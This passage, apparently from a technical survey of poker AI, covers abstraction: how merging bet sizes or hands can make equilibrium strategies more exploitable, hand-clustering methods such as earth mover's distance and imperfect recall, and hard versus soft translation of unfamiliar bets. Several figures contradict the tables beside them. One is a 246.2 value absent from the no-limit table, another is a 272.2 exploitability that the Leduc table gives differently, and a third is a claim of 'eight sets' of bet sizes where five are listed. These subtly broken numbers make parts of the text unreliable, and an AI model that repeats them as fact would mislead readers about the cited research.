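In the no-limit experiments, Waugh and colleagues removed actions instead. The full game allowed twelve bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in, and the abstractions allowed between one and four. So that adding a size always produced a true refinement, they interpreted any missing size as a pot-sized bet, or as all-in if the abstraction had no pot-sized bet. The figures are again the first player's exploitability in mb/h.

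| Bet sizes in the abstraction | Both players restricted | Only the opponent restricted | Only the first player restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 247.7 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 390.4 | 2.8 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 255.4 | 276.1 | 0.4 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 193.7 | 2.8 |
| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 94.0 | 103.2 | 0.4 |

Allowing both players a pot-sized bet in addition to all-in raises exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3, the highest value in the table. Giving the new bet to only the first player raises it to 246.2, so most of the increase comes from giving it to the opponent as well. With all four bet sizes, exploitability drops to 94.0.

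Limiting the first player to a few bet sizes barely increases its exploitability. A player who can bet only by going all-in is exploitable by 5.7 mb/h when solved against an opponent with every size, but by 238.0 mb/h when solved against an equally restricted opponent, even though it has the same strategies available in both cases. In every row, giving the first player all twelve sizes while the opponent stays restricted makes the strategy slightly more exploitable, because the solver finds more ways to profit from the opponent's inability to make certain bets.

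### Choosing among the equilibria

An abstract game may have many equilibria, as the game with columns a and b does, and the solver does not select for those that do well in the full game. Some of the added exploitability might therefore come from which equilibrium the solver happens to return. To measure how much, Waugh and colleagues wrote a linear program that finds the least exploitable equilibrium strategy of an abstract game.

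The program describes the player's strategy as a vector $x$ with one entry for each sequence of the player's own actions. Each entry is the probability that the player's choices produce that sequence, and the constraints $Ex = e$ and $x \ge 0$ keep the entries consistent. Matrix $A$ holds the player's payoffs against the abstract opponent, whose strategies satisfy similar constraints given by $F$ and $f$. Matrix $B$ holds the payoffs against an opponent with all the strategies of the full game, whose constraints are $G$ and $g$. The program is

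$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,v,x}\quad & v^{\top} g \\
\text{subject to}\quad & v^{\top} G \ge -x^{\top} B, \quad u^{\top} F \ge -x^{\top} A, \\
& u^{\top} f = t^*, \quad Ex = e, \quad x \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

By linear-programming duality, the smallest possible $u^{\top} f$ is the most that the abstract opponent can win against $x$, and the smallest possible $v^{\top} g$ is the most that the full opponent can win. The number $t^*$ is the value of the abstract game to the opponent. Requiring $u^{\top} f = t^*$ restricts $x$ to equilibrium strategies of the abstract game, and the minimization then picks the one that loses least to a best response in the full game. For the game with columns a and b, it would return $q = 8/9$. With a, b and c, it would return the only equilibrium strategy.

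In limit Leduc hold'em, the gain from choosing well ranged from more than 100 mb/h to almost nothing.

| First player | Opponent | Solver's choice | Best equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Merges all three ranks | 459.5 | 328.8 |
| Full information | Merges queen and king | 345.7 | 232.9 |
| Full information | Separates all three | 491.0 | 482.7 |
| Separates all three | Merges jack and queen | 401.3 | 340.3 |
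| Separates all three | Separates all three | 359.9 | 357.7 |
| Merges jack and queen | Separates all three | 274.1 | 273.8 |

Weak monotonicity still fails. Against an opponent who separates all three ranks, the exploitability of the best available strategy rises each time the first player gains information, from 273.8 to 357.7 and then to 482.7. Refining the opponent can also increase exploitability. A fully informed first player is less exploitable against an opponent who merges all three ranks (328.8) than against one who separates them (482.7). When both players are refined together, the best strategy for separate ranks has an exploitability of 357.7, compared with 272.2 for the strategy the solver found with the jack and queen merged.

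Running the program also takes as much computation as solving the player's abstraction against an unabstracted opponent, because it includes every strategy the opponent has in the full game. Solving against the unabstracted opponent already gives the least exploitable strategy the player can represent, whether or not it is an equilibrium strategy of the abstract game. It limits exploitability to 219.3 even for a first player who knows nothing about their own card until the public card appears. That is lower than the 232.9 for the best equilibrium strategy of a fully informed player against an opponent who merges the queen and king. The program is therefore more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

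A similar choice arises when a program recomputes part of its strategy during play, and a method that takes less computation is available in that case. To avoid becoming more exploitable, the program can solve an auxiliary game in which the opponent either enters the part being recomputed or takes the payoff they could already get against the old strategy. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show that such auxiliary games can have infinitely many equilibria, which can lead to very different results in the full game.

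In one example, player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 can guess, winning 1 if right and nothing if wrong, or forfeit and lose 1. An old strategy that forfeits half the time and guesses heads half the time guarantees only $-1/2$, while guessing heads and tails equally often guarantees $1/2$. Yet both are equilibrium strategies of one standard auxiliary game, because player 2 prefers to take the old strategy's payoff in either case. Player 1's choice after that point therefore doesn't affect the result.

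Kubíček and colleagues have the solver give the opponent at least a tiny probability of entering each such position, so player 1 needs a sensible reply there. In tests on Leduc hold'em and two other small games, this reduced the exploitability of the whole strategy by more than half in some cases, with little extra computation. The method improves the choice among equilibria of the auxiliary game, but it does not restore monotonicity when both players use abstractions.

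### Why competitions had not revealed the problem

Waugh's thesis offers an explanation for the earlier success of larger abstractions. In a tournament between 25 strategies for limit Leduc hold'em, modelled on the annual competition, a strategy's exploitability correlated only weakly with its finishing position. The correlation was 0.15 when Waugh ranked the strategies by total winnings, and 0.30 when the weakest were eliminated one by one. The fully informed strategy solved against an opponent with separate ranks came second in total winnings, although its exploitability averaged 388 mb/h over the two seats, while an exact equilibrium strategy came fourth.

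None of the entrants adapted to its opponents, so none targeted the flaws that a best response would exploit. They won mainly when others made outright mistakes, plays that cannot be right against any sensible opponent. Waugh measured these mistakes by the most a strategy could lose to an opponent using some equilibrium strategy of the full game. For the runner-up, this was only about 14 mb/h. Strategies from larger abstract games tended to make fewer of these mistakes, though not always. This fits the competition results but does not imply that the strategies were hard to exploit.

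It is less clear how often a finer abstraction produces a weaker strategy. Waugh and colleagues did not design Leduc hold'em or their abstractions to produce counterexamples, and they expected the problem to be common in larger poker games. Fu and colleagues call it "rare". They tested a poker game with 40 cards and three betting rounds, where grouping hands in a way that kept information from earlier rounds gave less exploitable strategies than a coarser grouping that discarded it, whether or not the opponent also used an abstraction. But they compared only a few groupings in a single game, which is too little to establish how rare the problem is. In full-size limit hold'em, finer abstractions have usually given less exploitable strategies, with some exceptions.

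## Merging hidden information: grouping poker hands

Two abstractions with the same number of buckets can differ severalfold in exploitability, depending on which hands they group together. The earliest automatic methods grouped hands by a single number, the average chance of winning. Later methods compare all the ways a hand might develop, and many also use imperfect recall to save memory.

### Strength as a single number

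Once all five public cards are on the table, a hand's *strength* (HS) is the probability that it beats a random opposing hand. Before that, strength depends on the cards to come, so programs use *expected hand strength* (E[HS]), the average HS over every way of dealing the remaining public cards. A designer can rank all hands by E[HS] and divide the ranking into *percentile buckets* with equal numbers of hands.

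The average, E[HS], doesn't measure how much a hand's strength may change. Suppose one public card is still to come, and it is a heart half the time. The opponent's hand is high or low with equal probability. A "steady" hand beats the low hand and loses to the high one, whichever card comes. A "drawing" hand beats both if a heart comes and loses to both otherwise. Each wins half the time, so E[HS] is 1/2 for both. But once the card is dealt, the steady hand's strength is still 1/2, while the drawing hand's is either 0 or 1.

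Designers tried to separate such hands by averaging the square of the strength:

$$E[HS^2] = E[HS]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(HS)$$

This gives 1/4 for the steady hand and 1/2 for the drawing hand. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme that combines the two measures, for example by sorting hands into five percentile buckets by E[HS²] and then splitting each bucket in two by E[HS]. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program, used this kind of nesting from 2007 to 2009.

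### What a shared bucket costs

A player who puts the steady and drawing hands in one bucket has to bet the same way with both. To see how this hurts the player, suppose they are equally likely to hold either hand, and each side has anted one chip. Before the last card, the opponent can check, which leads straight to the showdown, or bet two chips, and the player must then call or fold.

A player who can tell the two hands apart should always call with the drawing hand and call half the time with the steady one. The opponent then wins an average of 1/4 of a chip per game. A player who merges them must call with the same probability $p$ in both cases. By betting, the opponent then earns $1+p/2$ on average with the high hand and $1-5p/2$ with the low one. Checking the low hand earns $-1/2$, so the opponent's best average is

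$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{p}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\max\left(1-\tfrac{5p}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right)$$

This is smallest at $p=3/5$, where it equals 2/5. The merger therefore costs the player at least 0.15 of a chip per game. At $p=3/5$, the player calls too often with the steady hand (60% of the time instead of 50%) and folds the drawing hand 40% of the time, when it should never fold that hand. Most of the opponent's profit comes from betting the high hand, and the opponent doesn't need to know which of the two hands the player has.

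Merging distorts bluffing in the same way. In Kuhn's game, for example, a player II who merges the 1 and the 2 has to bluff equally often with each.

The steady and drawing hands are equally strong only against a random hand. When an opponent bets only the high hand, the steady hand never wins a called bet, while the drawing hand still wins half the time. Hand strength does not reflect this difference because it does not account for what the opponent's betting reveals.

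### Comparing whole distributions

Real hold'em has many such pairs of hands. Before any public cards appear, a pair of sixes has an expected strength of 0.633, and the king and queen of spades have 0.634. The sixes usually finish close to that average, while the king and queen usually finish well above or below it, depending on whether the public cards help them.

Johanson and colleagues compare hands by their full distributions of final strength, using *earth mover's distance*. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For strengths on a line from 0 to 1,

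$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,Q)=\int_0^1 |F_P(x)-F_Q(x)|\,dx$$

where $F_P(x)$ is the probability that the final strength is at most $x$. The steady and drawing hands are 1/2 apart, since half of the steady hand's probability has to move from 1/2 to 0 and the other half from 1/2 to 1. The table gives both measures for four hold'em hands. Johanson and colleagues used a different scale for earth mover's distance, so only the relative sizes matter.

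| Hands compared | Difference in E[HS] | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of sixes; king and queen of spades | 0.001 | 5.286 |
| Pair of fours; jack and ten of spades | 0.005 | 6.212 |
| Pair of fours; pair of sixes | 0.063 | 3.101 |
| Jack and ten of spades; king and queen of spades | 0.059 | 3.103 |

With two buckets for these four hands, grouping by E[HS] would put the sixes with the king-queen and the fours with the jack-ten. Grouping by earth mover's distance would put the two pairs in one bucket and the two spade hands in the other.

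Given a distance, the standard clustering algorithm *k-means* can form the buckets. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each hand to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its hands, and repeats until the groups settle. *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) applied it to hold'em in place of an earlier algorithm that merged hands greedily. If hand A resembled B and B resembled C, the earlier algorithm also grouped A with C, and a long chain of these merges could join very different hands. Gilpin and Sandholm still measured similarity by the chance of winning, but they let some first-round buckets have more subdivisions than others. With 15 first-round buckets and a limit of 225 in the second round, they tried splitting each of the 15 into anything from 1 to 30 parts and used an integer program to find the allocation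 with the smallest expected error.

The mean and variance of a hand's final strength don't fully describe its possible outcomes. Suppose one hand finishes with strength 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Another finishes at 0 with probability 0.18, at 1 with probability 0.18, and otherwise at 0.5. Both have mean 0.5 and variance 0.09, but only the second can become unbeatable.

Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2007), in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*, argue that the timing of information also matters. Two hands may have the same distribution of final strengths, but the next card may reveal how strong one is, while the other remains uncertain until the last card. The first hand is better because the player pays less to find out. The distribution doesn't capture this difference, so their *potential-aware* abstraction describes each hand by its probabilities of moving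 into each bucket of the next round.

Potential-aware abstraction has to start from the end of the game. Gilpin and colleagues first sorted the 2.8 billion possible combinations of cards in the last round into 5 clusters by their chance of winning. They then described each third-round hand by its probabilities of reaching those 5 clusters, and grouped these hands into 10 clusters. In the same way, they formed 20 second-round clusters and finally grouped the 1,326 starting hands into 20 clusters. In *Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2014) combined this approach with earth mover's distance and imperfect recall. Fu and colleagues treat the combination as the leading method.

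Another way to describe a hand is to measure its strength against different kinds of opposing hands. Johanson and colleagues divided the 169 kinds of starting hand into eight groups and measured each hand against every group. The pair of sixes wins about 80% of the time against the weakest group and 18% against pairs of eights or better. The king and queen of spades win about 65% and 39% of the time against the same two groups.

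### When richer descriptions pay off

*Abstraction Agent* compares groupings in two endgames of no-limit hold'em taken from Libratus, a program that beat top professionals. Each endgame starts with four public cards already dealt. The table gives exploitability within the endgame only, as a percentage of the pot. The figures come from exact best responses and are averaged over the two players.

One method groups hands by E[HS]. The other gives a large language model, GPT-5.5, a description of the game and has it propose features, such as a hand's potential to improve or the risk that an opponent will draw a better one. The model scores every hand on each feature from 0 to 1. The program then drops features that barely vary or largely duplicate others, and groups the hands by applying k-means to the remaining features.

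| Buckets | First endgame, E[HS] | First endgame, model's features | Second endgame, E[HS] | Second endgame, model's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.35 | 4.37 | 10.88 | 13.59 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 5.92 | 4.83 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 1.02 |

E[HS], a single number, does better with 20 buckets, but with 100, the model's features reduce exploitability by about 60%. Once the buckets separate the main levels of strength, dividing hands further by strength adds little, while with several features, more buckets can still capture differences between hands. Two smaller language models did worse than E[HS] at both 50 and 100 buckets, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the features.

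At 50 buckets, a conventional method that used both the average (E[HS]) and the standard deviation of final hand strength had the lowest exploitability, at 0.53% of the pot in the first endgame and 2.54% in the second. Adding the standard deviation to E[HS] reduced exploitability by 72% and 57%, respectively. Timing could not matter here because only one card was still to come.

The effect also appeared outside poker, in a game invented for the same experiments. Each player has a hidden vehicle with a power, a grip and one favoured terrain out of five. The players bet before and after they learn the terrain, and the vehicle that travels farther wins. Vehicles with the same power and grip have the same expected distance whichever terrain they favour, so a ranking by expected distance groups them together. Measured by an exact best response in the full game, the strategy built from the language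 model's features was 8% less exploitable than the one built from this ranking with 5 buckets, and 34% less exploitable with 30. It was roughly as exploitable as a strategy built by grouping vehicles by the mean and standard deviation of their distance.

Johanson and colleagues found a similar pattern in full limit hold'em. They used CFR-BR, a variant of CFR that solves an abstraction against an unrestricted opponent and so approaches the least exploitable strategy the abstraction can represent. As the number of buckets rose, exploitability fell faster for groupings based on distributions than for percentile buckets.

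### Forgetting earlier buckets

In an abstraction with perfect recall, each bucket is defined by the whole path that led to it. If the first round has ten buckets and each bucket splits into ten in every later round, a player has 10,000 buckets by the fourth and last round. Many of these buckets contain hands that are now almost the same as hands in other buckets and differ only in how they got there.

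Under imperfect recall, the player remembers the betting but not the earlier buckets. The designer clusters all the hands of a round together, regardless of their past, and can choose the number of buckets for each round separately. This helps because buckets in the last round use the most memory. In limit hold'em, a player may have to act after 70 different betting sequences in the second round, 630 in the third and 5,670 in the last, and needs a separate strategy entry for each bucket after each sequence. Removing one last-round bucket therefore frees enough memory for 9 more in the third round or 81 in the second.

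Johanson and colleagues cut the last round from 10,000 buckets to 9,000. They used the memory this saved to give the second and third rounds 9,000 buckets each and each of the 169 kinds of starting hand its own bucket. The abstract game stayed at 57.3 million information sets. With perfect recall, a game of that size with all 169 starting hands separated could have split each bucket into only four in each later round.

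The figures are exploitability in the full game of limit hold'em, in mbb/g. The first two columns of figures are for strategies from CFR-BR, and the last two are for strategies from ordinary CFR, where both players use the abstraction.

| Grouping in rounds 1–3; round 4 | CFR-BR, perfect recall | CFR-BR, imperfect recall | CFR, perfect recall | CFR, imperfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile; percentile | 89.6 | 94.8 | 288.9 | 358.2 |
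| Earth mover's; percentile | 90.7 | 80.6 | 281.6 | 339.9 |
| Earth mover's; eight opponent groups | 84.0 | 64.8 | 282.9 | 282.4 |
| Eight opponent groups; same | 105.5 | 73.1 | 330.3 | 291.6 |

With CFR-BR, imperfect recall gave a less exploitable strategy than perfect recall for five of the six groupings tested. With ordinary CFR, it gave a more exploitable one for four of the six. Ordinary CFR fits each strategy to an opponent that groups hands the same way, which adds roughly 200 mbb/g or more of exploitability in every case shown, far more than the difference between the groupings. In matches between the CFR strategies, however, every program with imperfect recall beat every program with perfect recall. The best of them won 24.8 mbb/g against its perfect-recall counterpart, although the two were almost equally exploitable.

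Johanson and colleagues also tested the effect of forgetting separately from the effect of redistributing buckets. They built an imperfect-recall abstraction with the same number of buckets in each round as the perfect-recall one (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000). Its CFR-BR exploitability was 89.8 mbb/g, compared with 84.0 for perfect recall, and fell to 64.8 only after they moved buckets from the last round to earlier ones. In this case, forgetting alone increased exploitability, but it was worthwhile because the saved memory could be used for more buckets in earlier rounds.

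With imperfect recall, CFR loses its usual guarantee, and the game may have no equilibrium in strategies that randomize separately at each information set. CFR-BR has no general proof of convergence there either, although bounds exist for some special classes. The figure of 64.8 is still the exact exploitability of one strategy, so the best strategy in that abstraction is at most that exploitable.

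### How many hands a method can tell apart

Fu and colleagues argue against forgetting by counting how many classes of hands a method could at most tell apart. They define a method's *resolution bound* as a partition of the hands that is at least as fine as any grouping the method could produce with any number of buckets. For methods that use only present and future information, they build this partition backwards from the last round. Two hands in the last round are in the same class if they win, tie and lose equally often against a random hand. In earlier rounds, two hands are in the same class if they have the same probability of moving into each class of the next round. Fu and colleagues prove that neither grouping by expected strength nor Ganzfried and Sandholm's method can separate two hands in the same class.

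A second partition also records the classes that a hand belonged to in earlier rounds. For limit hold'em, the numbers of classes are:

| Round | All strategically distinct hands | Present and future only | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

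When the classes ignore history, there are fewer on the river than on the flop, although players know more by then. After the last card, an opponent can have any of 990 hands, and a hand's class depends only on how many of those it beats, ties and loses to. On average, about 117,000 distinct hands share each river class.

Fu and colleagues point out that the nine combinations of private and public card in Leduc hold'em fall into only three classes in the second round. One class contains a queen when the public card is a king, and a king when the public card is a jack. Each beats two of the opponent's four possible cards, ties with one and loses to one. But the queen loses to a king, which an opponent has good reason to raise with in the first round, while the king loses to a jack, which an opponent has much less reason to raise with. After the opponent raises in the first round, the queen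 is therefore more likely to be beaten, yet a player who merges the two hands must play them alike. Classifying hands by private card as well separates the two and raises the number of classes from three to seven.

The bound is a limited criticism of actual programs. Johanson and colleagues' main abstraction had 9,000 buckets on the river, fewer than the 20,687 classes available. The bound also applies only to methods that measure a hand's strength against a random hand. Measuring strength against eight groups of opposing hands can split a class without using any history. In the table of limit hold'em results, replacing percentile buckets with this measure in the last round alone reduced the second grouping's CFR-BR exploitability from 80.6 to 64.8 mbb/g under imperfect recall.

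Fu and colleagues measured exploitability in the full version of a 40-card game in which each player has two private cards, two public cards appear one at a time, and the best three-card hand wins. The partition with history did much better than the one without, and almost as well as keeping all strategically distinct hands separate. But it had 51,228 classes in the last round, compared with 3,957 for the partition without history, so its advantage might have come from the number of classes alone.

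### Using history without storing all of it

*KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) removes that difference. The method describes a hand by its chances of losing, tying and winning in the current round and in each earlier one. The distance between two hands is a weighted sum of earth mover's distances, one per round:

$$D = \sum_{j=0}^{k} w_j\,\mathrm{EMD}\left(q_{r-j},\, q'_{r-j}\right)$$

Here $q_{r-j}$ and $q'_{r-j}$ are the two hands' chances $j$ rounds before the current round $r$, and $w_j$ is the weight on that round. Moving probability from a loss to a tie counts as one step, and from a loss to a win as two. K-means then groups the hands into as many buckets as the designer's computing resources allow. Hands with different pasts can still share a bucket, so this too is imperfect recall, but a large difference in their pasts now separates them into different buckets.

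Fu and colleagues again measured exploitability in the full 40-card game, in thousandths of an ante per game, with and without an abstraction for the opponent. With 3,957 last-round buckets each, the new method gave less exploitable strategies than the partition without history, even with the worst weights they tried. With only 100, 225 and 396 buckets in the three rounds, it also did better than grouping by expected strength and Ganzfried and Sandholm's method, whichever weights they used. The best weights in that test were 16 for the current round, 4 for the previous one and 1 for the first, which give history little influence.

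The comparison with Ganzfried and Sandholm's method is less reliable than the other comparison. That method uses approximate distances, which kept the clustering from converging, and Fu and colleagues stopped it after 1,000 iterations. They published the results as graphs for a single small game, and for hold'em they only counted classes.

Both groups' results nevertheless suggest that, in limit hold'em, memory is better used to distinguish hands by their present state than by their past. Perfect recall uses memory to preserve every distinction in a hand's past, including those that no longer matter. But discarding the past completely merges hands that a player should treat differently because of an opponent's earlier betting. In Johanson and colleagues' test with equal numbers of buckets, forgetting the past worsened the result by about 6 mbb/g, while redistributing the memory improved it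 by four times that amount. These experiments did not test whether giving a small weight to a hand's history would reduce the remaining 64.8 mbb/g.

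## Leaving out actions: how unfamiliar bets are misread

A poker program that groups hands still has a bucket for every hand it could receive, but one that leaves out bet sizes has to translate most of an opponent's possible bets into sizes it includes. After translating a bet, the program may be wrong about how many chips are in the pot for the rest of the hand. Opponents can cause this error on purpose because they choose their bets but not their cards.

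### Which bets to keep

*A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player* (Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, 2008) describes Tartanian, an early no-limit program. In its version of the game, the blinds were 1 and 2 chips and each player started with 1,000, so the first player to act had 999 options. Tartanian's model included only folding, calling, betting half the pot, betting the whole pot and going all-in.

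These are bets that people often make. If a player bets half the pot, say 1 chip into a pot of 2, the opponent can call 1 chip to win 3 and breaks even by winning 25% of the time. As a bluff, the same bet makes a profit if the opponent folds more than one time in three. Gilpin and colleagues left out very small bets because an opponent can call them with almost any hand. They thought going all-in was a bad idea in most situations, but kept it partly because it made the model more robust to large bets. Years later, the most successful competition programs still used only a few fractions of the pot as bet sizes, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016).

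The simplest way to translate a bet that isn't in the model is to pick the nearest amount that is. For the first player to act, a pot-sized bet adds 5 chips and an all-in bet adds 999. A bet of 500 is slightly closer to 5, so the program would treat it as a bet of 5 chips and call with hands that are far too weak.

Tartanian used this rule in the 2007 competition, where it played under the name GS3 and came second of ten. *State Translation in No-Limit Poker* (Schnizlein, 2009) describes GS3's match against PokeMinn, which Schnizlein had helped to write in a hurry. PokeMinn finished ninth, but won an average of 42 big blinds per hand from GS3. It regularly bet more than 100 chips into a pot of 12 or fewer and then went all-in. GS3 treated the first bet as pot-sized and called, then folded to the second. The tournament coordinator remarked that GS3 would have crushed PokeMinn if PokeMinn's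 bets had really been the sizes GS3 treated them as.

### Hard translation

Gilpin and colleagues proposed comparing bets by ratio instead of distance. The bet of 500 is 100 times the pot-sized bet, but the all-in bet is only about twice 500, so the program should treat 500 as all-in. In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) formalize this rule by defining the *geometric similarity* of two bets as the smaller divided by the larger. The program treats each real bet as the most similar bet in its abstract game. They call any rule that always translates a given real bet to the same abstract bet *hard translation*.

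For a real bet $b$ between abstract bets $b_1$ and $b_2$, the reading changes where the two similarities are equal:

$$\frac{b_1}{b}=\frac{b}{b_2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\sqrt{b_1 b_2}$$

If the abstract bets are 10 and 1,000, the boundary between them is 100. A bet of 99 has a similarity of 0.101 to 10 and 0.099 to 1,000, so the program treats it as a bet of 10. It treats a bet of 101 as a bet of 1,000.

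The program translates the betting one action at a time, so errors can build up over a hand. In an example from Schnizlein's thesis, each player has 1,000 chips, the pot is 4, and the program's abstraction includes only pot-sized and all-in bets. The opponent bets 63, just below the size that the program would treat as all-in. The program treats it as a bet of 4 and calls. The pot is now 130, but the program records it as 12. The opponent then bets 348, again just below the boundary. After another call, the pot is 826, but the program records it as 36.

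Suppose the opponent now bets all of their remaining 587 chips. Calling would cost the program 587 and create a final pot of 2,000, so calling is profitable with any hand that wins more than 29% of the time. But in the program's model of the game, each player has put in only 18 chips and calling costs 982, so it calculates that it should fold any hand that wins less than 49% of the time.

### Large bets with good hands, small bets with bad ones

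A game with a single bet shows how an opponent can profit from hard translation. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen's solution to the game. The bettor is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and knows which. The other player doesn't know, and must call or fold if the bettor bets.

Suppose the bettor bets $x$ times the pot and the other player calls with probability $c$. In units of the pot, a bluff then earns $(1-c)-xc$ on average. The caller should make this zero, so that the bettor gains nothing by bluffing more or less often:

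$$c=\frac{1}{1+x}$$

The right response to a pot-sized bet is therefore to call half the time.

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, the bettor has 1,000 chips, and the program's abstract game allows only a check, a bet of 10 or a bet of 1,000. The program correctly calls a bet of 10 half the time and a bet of 1,000 one time in 101. Against perfect play, the winning hand earns at most 19.9 chips on average, by betting everything. But if the bettor bets 99 against this program, it treats the bet as 10 and calls half the time, so the winning hand earns $10+99/2=59.5$ chips on average.

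A bettor with a losing hand does best to bet near the bottom of a band. Schnizlein and colleagues count a check as a bet of one chip, which puts the boundary between a check and a bet of 10 at about 3.2. A bluff of 4 chips therefore works as often as a bluff of 10 and earns an average of 3 chips, when it should earn nothing. A bluff of 101 earns 8.9 chips because the program treats it as an all-in bet and almost always folds.

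To exploit the program this way, an opponent needs to know only which bets the program treats as the same, and about a hundred hands of play are enough to estimate that. Schnizlein and colleagues point out that merged cards are usually harder to exploit, because an opponent can't choose which cards are dealt and may also need to know how the program plays the merged hands.

### Soft translation

Gilpin and colleagues had also considered choosing between the two nearest bets at random, with probabilities that depend on distance. They objected that a program using this rule would still treat the bet of 500 as a pot-sized bet about half the time. The *soft translation* of Schnizlein and colleagues also chooses at random, but bases the probabilities on geometric similarity. It gives the two neighbouring bets the weights

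$$w_1=\frac{b_1/b-b_1/b_2}{1-b_1/b_2},\qquad w_2=\frac{b/b_2-b_1/b_2}{1-b_1/b_2}$$

and reads $b$ as $b_1$ with probability $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$. A bet that is in the abstract game keeps its own meaning, since its weight is 1 and its neighbour's is 0. With abstract bets of 10 and 1,000, the program reads 99 as 10 about 50.6% of the time, and 101 as 10 about 49.4% of the time. The sharp boundary at 100 is gone. The program has to keep the same reading for the rest of the hand, because otherwise it could find itself at a point that its own strategy would never have reached.

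Schnizlein and colleagues tested the two methods at blinds of \$1 and \$2, with \$1,000 for each player. Both programs used the same stored strategy, limited to folding, calling, betting the pot or going all-in. They differed only in how they translated other bets. Each result comes from ten million hands. Each set of cards was played twice, with the players' seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

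One opponent ignored its cards, called until the flop, and then folded to any bet. If nobody bet, it made the largest bet that hard translation maps to a pot-sized bet, and on the turn it made the smallest bet that hard translation maps to all-in. Another opponent used the same stored strategy as the programs it faced, but bet at the top of each band with the best quarter of its hands and at the bottom with the rest. A third did the reverse. The table gives each opponent's average winnings in dollars per hand.

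| Opponent | Against hard translation | Against soft translation |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks at its cards | 27.01 | −5.66 |
| Bets large with good hands, small with bad | 5.42 | 1.50 |
| Bets small with good hands, large with bad | −5.16 | −0.95 |
| Always uses 75% of the pot in place of a pot-sized bet | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A program that folded every hand would lose \$1.50 per hand, so hard translation lost eighteen times as much to an opponent that ignored its cards. Yet the program that won the previous year's competition used hard translation and beat the runner-up by \$0.22 per hand, evidently because its opponents were not trying to exploit it. Soft translation did slightly worse than hard translation against the opponent that bet 75% of the pot without trying to exploit anything, though the difference is close to the margin of error.

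These opponents show only that particular attacks work, but in no-limit Leduc hold'em with twelve chips per player, Schnizlein and colleagues could compute an exact best response. They kept all the cards distinct, so the losses come only from missing bet sizes and translation. The table gives the best responder's average winnings from each seat, in chips per hand. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 1 chip per hand.

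| Bet sizes in the abstraction | Seat 1, hard | Seat 1, soft | Seat 2, hard | Seat 2, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in | 1.19 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 0.88 |
| Pot, all-in | 1.44 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Half the pot, all-in | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Soft translation reduced the loss in both seats for all eight sets of bet sizes tested. But with only pot-sized and all-in bets, the program still lost about 0.93 chips per hand averaged over the two seats, nearly as much as it would lose by always folding. Adding bet sizes often helped more than changing the translation rule, but with soft translation, adding a pot-sized bet to a set with only all-in bets increased the loss in both seats.

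### The real pot and the believed pot

Once the program's record of the pot is wrong, it can compare the next bet with either the real pot or the recorded one. In the example where the pot grew to 826 chips, it used the real pot. If it instead used the recorded pot and counted any extra chips already in the real pot as part of the opponent's next bet, it would treat any second bet above 50 chips as all-in. Calling a 50-chip bet would bring the real pot to only 230 chips.

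Schnizlein compared the two approaches. The figures are the opponent's winnings in mbb/g, in the same game with 1,000 chips per player. The dollar amounts above correspond to the approach that uses the real pot, although the thesis gives slightly different results for soft translation.

| Opponent | Real pot, hard | Real pot, soft | Believed pot, hard | Believed pot, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at its cards | 13,506 | −2,753 | 15,458 | 5,696 |
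| Bets large with good hands, small with bad | 2,711 | 841 | 1,053 | 554 |

The opponent that ignores its cards loses to soft translation only if the program uses the real pot. Its plan of two bets works as intended about a quarter of the time and fails badly about a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the program treats the first bet as all-in and usually folds at once. If the program uses the believed pot, the opponent needs a smaller second bet for the program to treat it as all-in, so the opponent loses less when the plan fails and makes a profit overall.

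Even so, using the believed pot gave lower losses to a best response in nearly every Leduc test. With pot-sized and all-in bets, the loss to an opponent in seat 1 using the believed pot was 1.14 chips with hard translation and 0.90 with soft, compared with 1.44 and 0.92 using the real pot. Which approach does better therefore depends on the opponent, and the best response is the only one that tests the whole strategy.

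Another of Schnizlein's experiments supports the same conclusion. The program never took an action that either of its two possible readings of a bet ruled out. Using the believed pot, it won 6,114 mbb/g from the opponent that ignored its own cards, whereas with ordinary soft translation it had lost 5,696. But in Leduc, with half-pot and all-in bets, a best responder in seat 2 could win 2.84 chips per hand from the modified program, up from 0.49.

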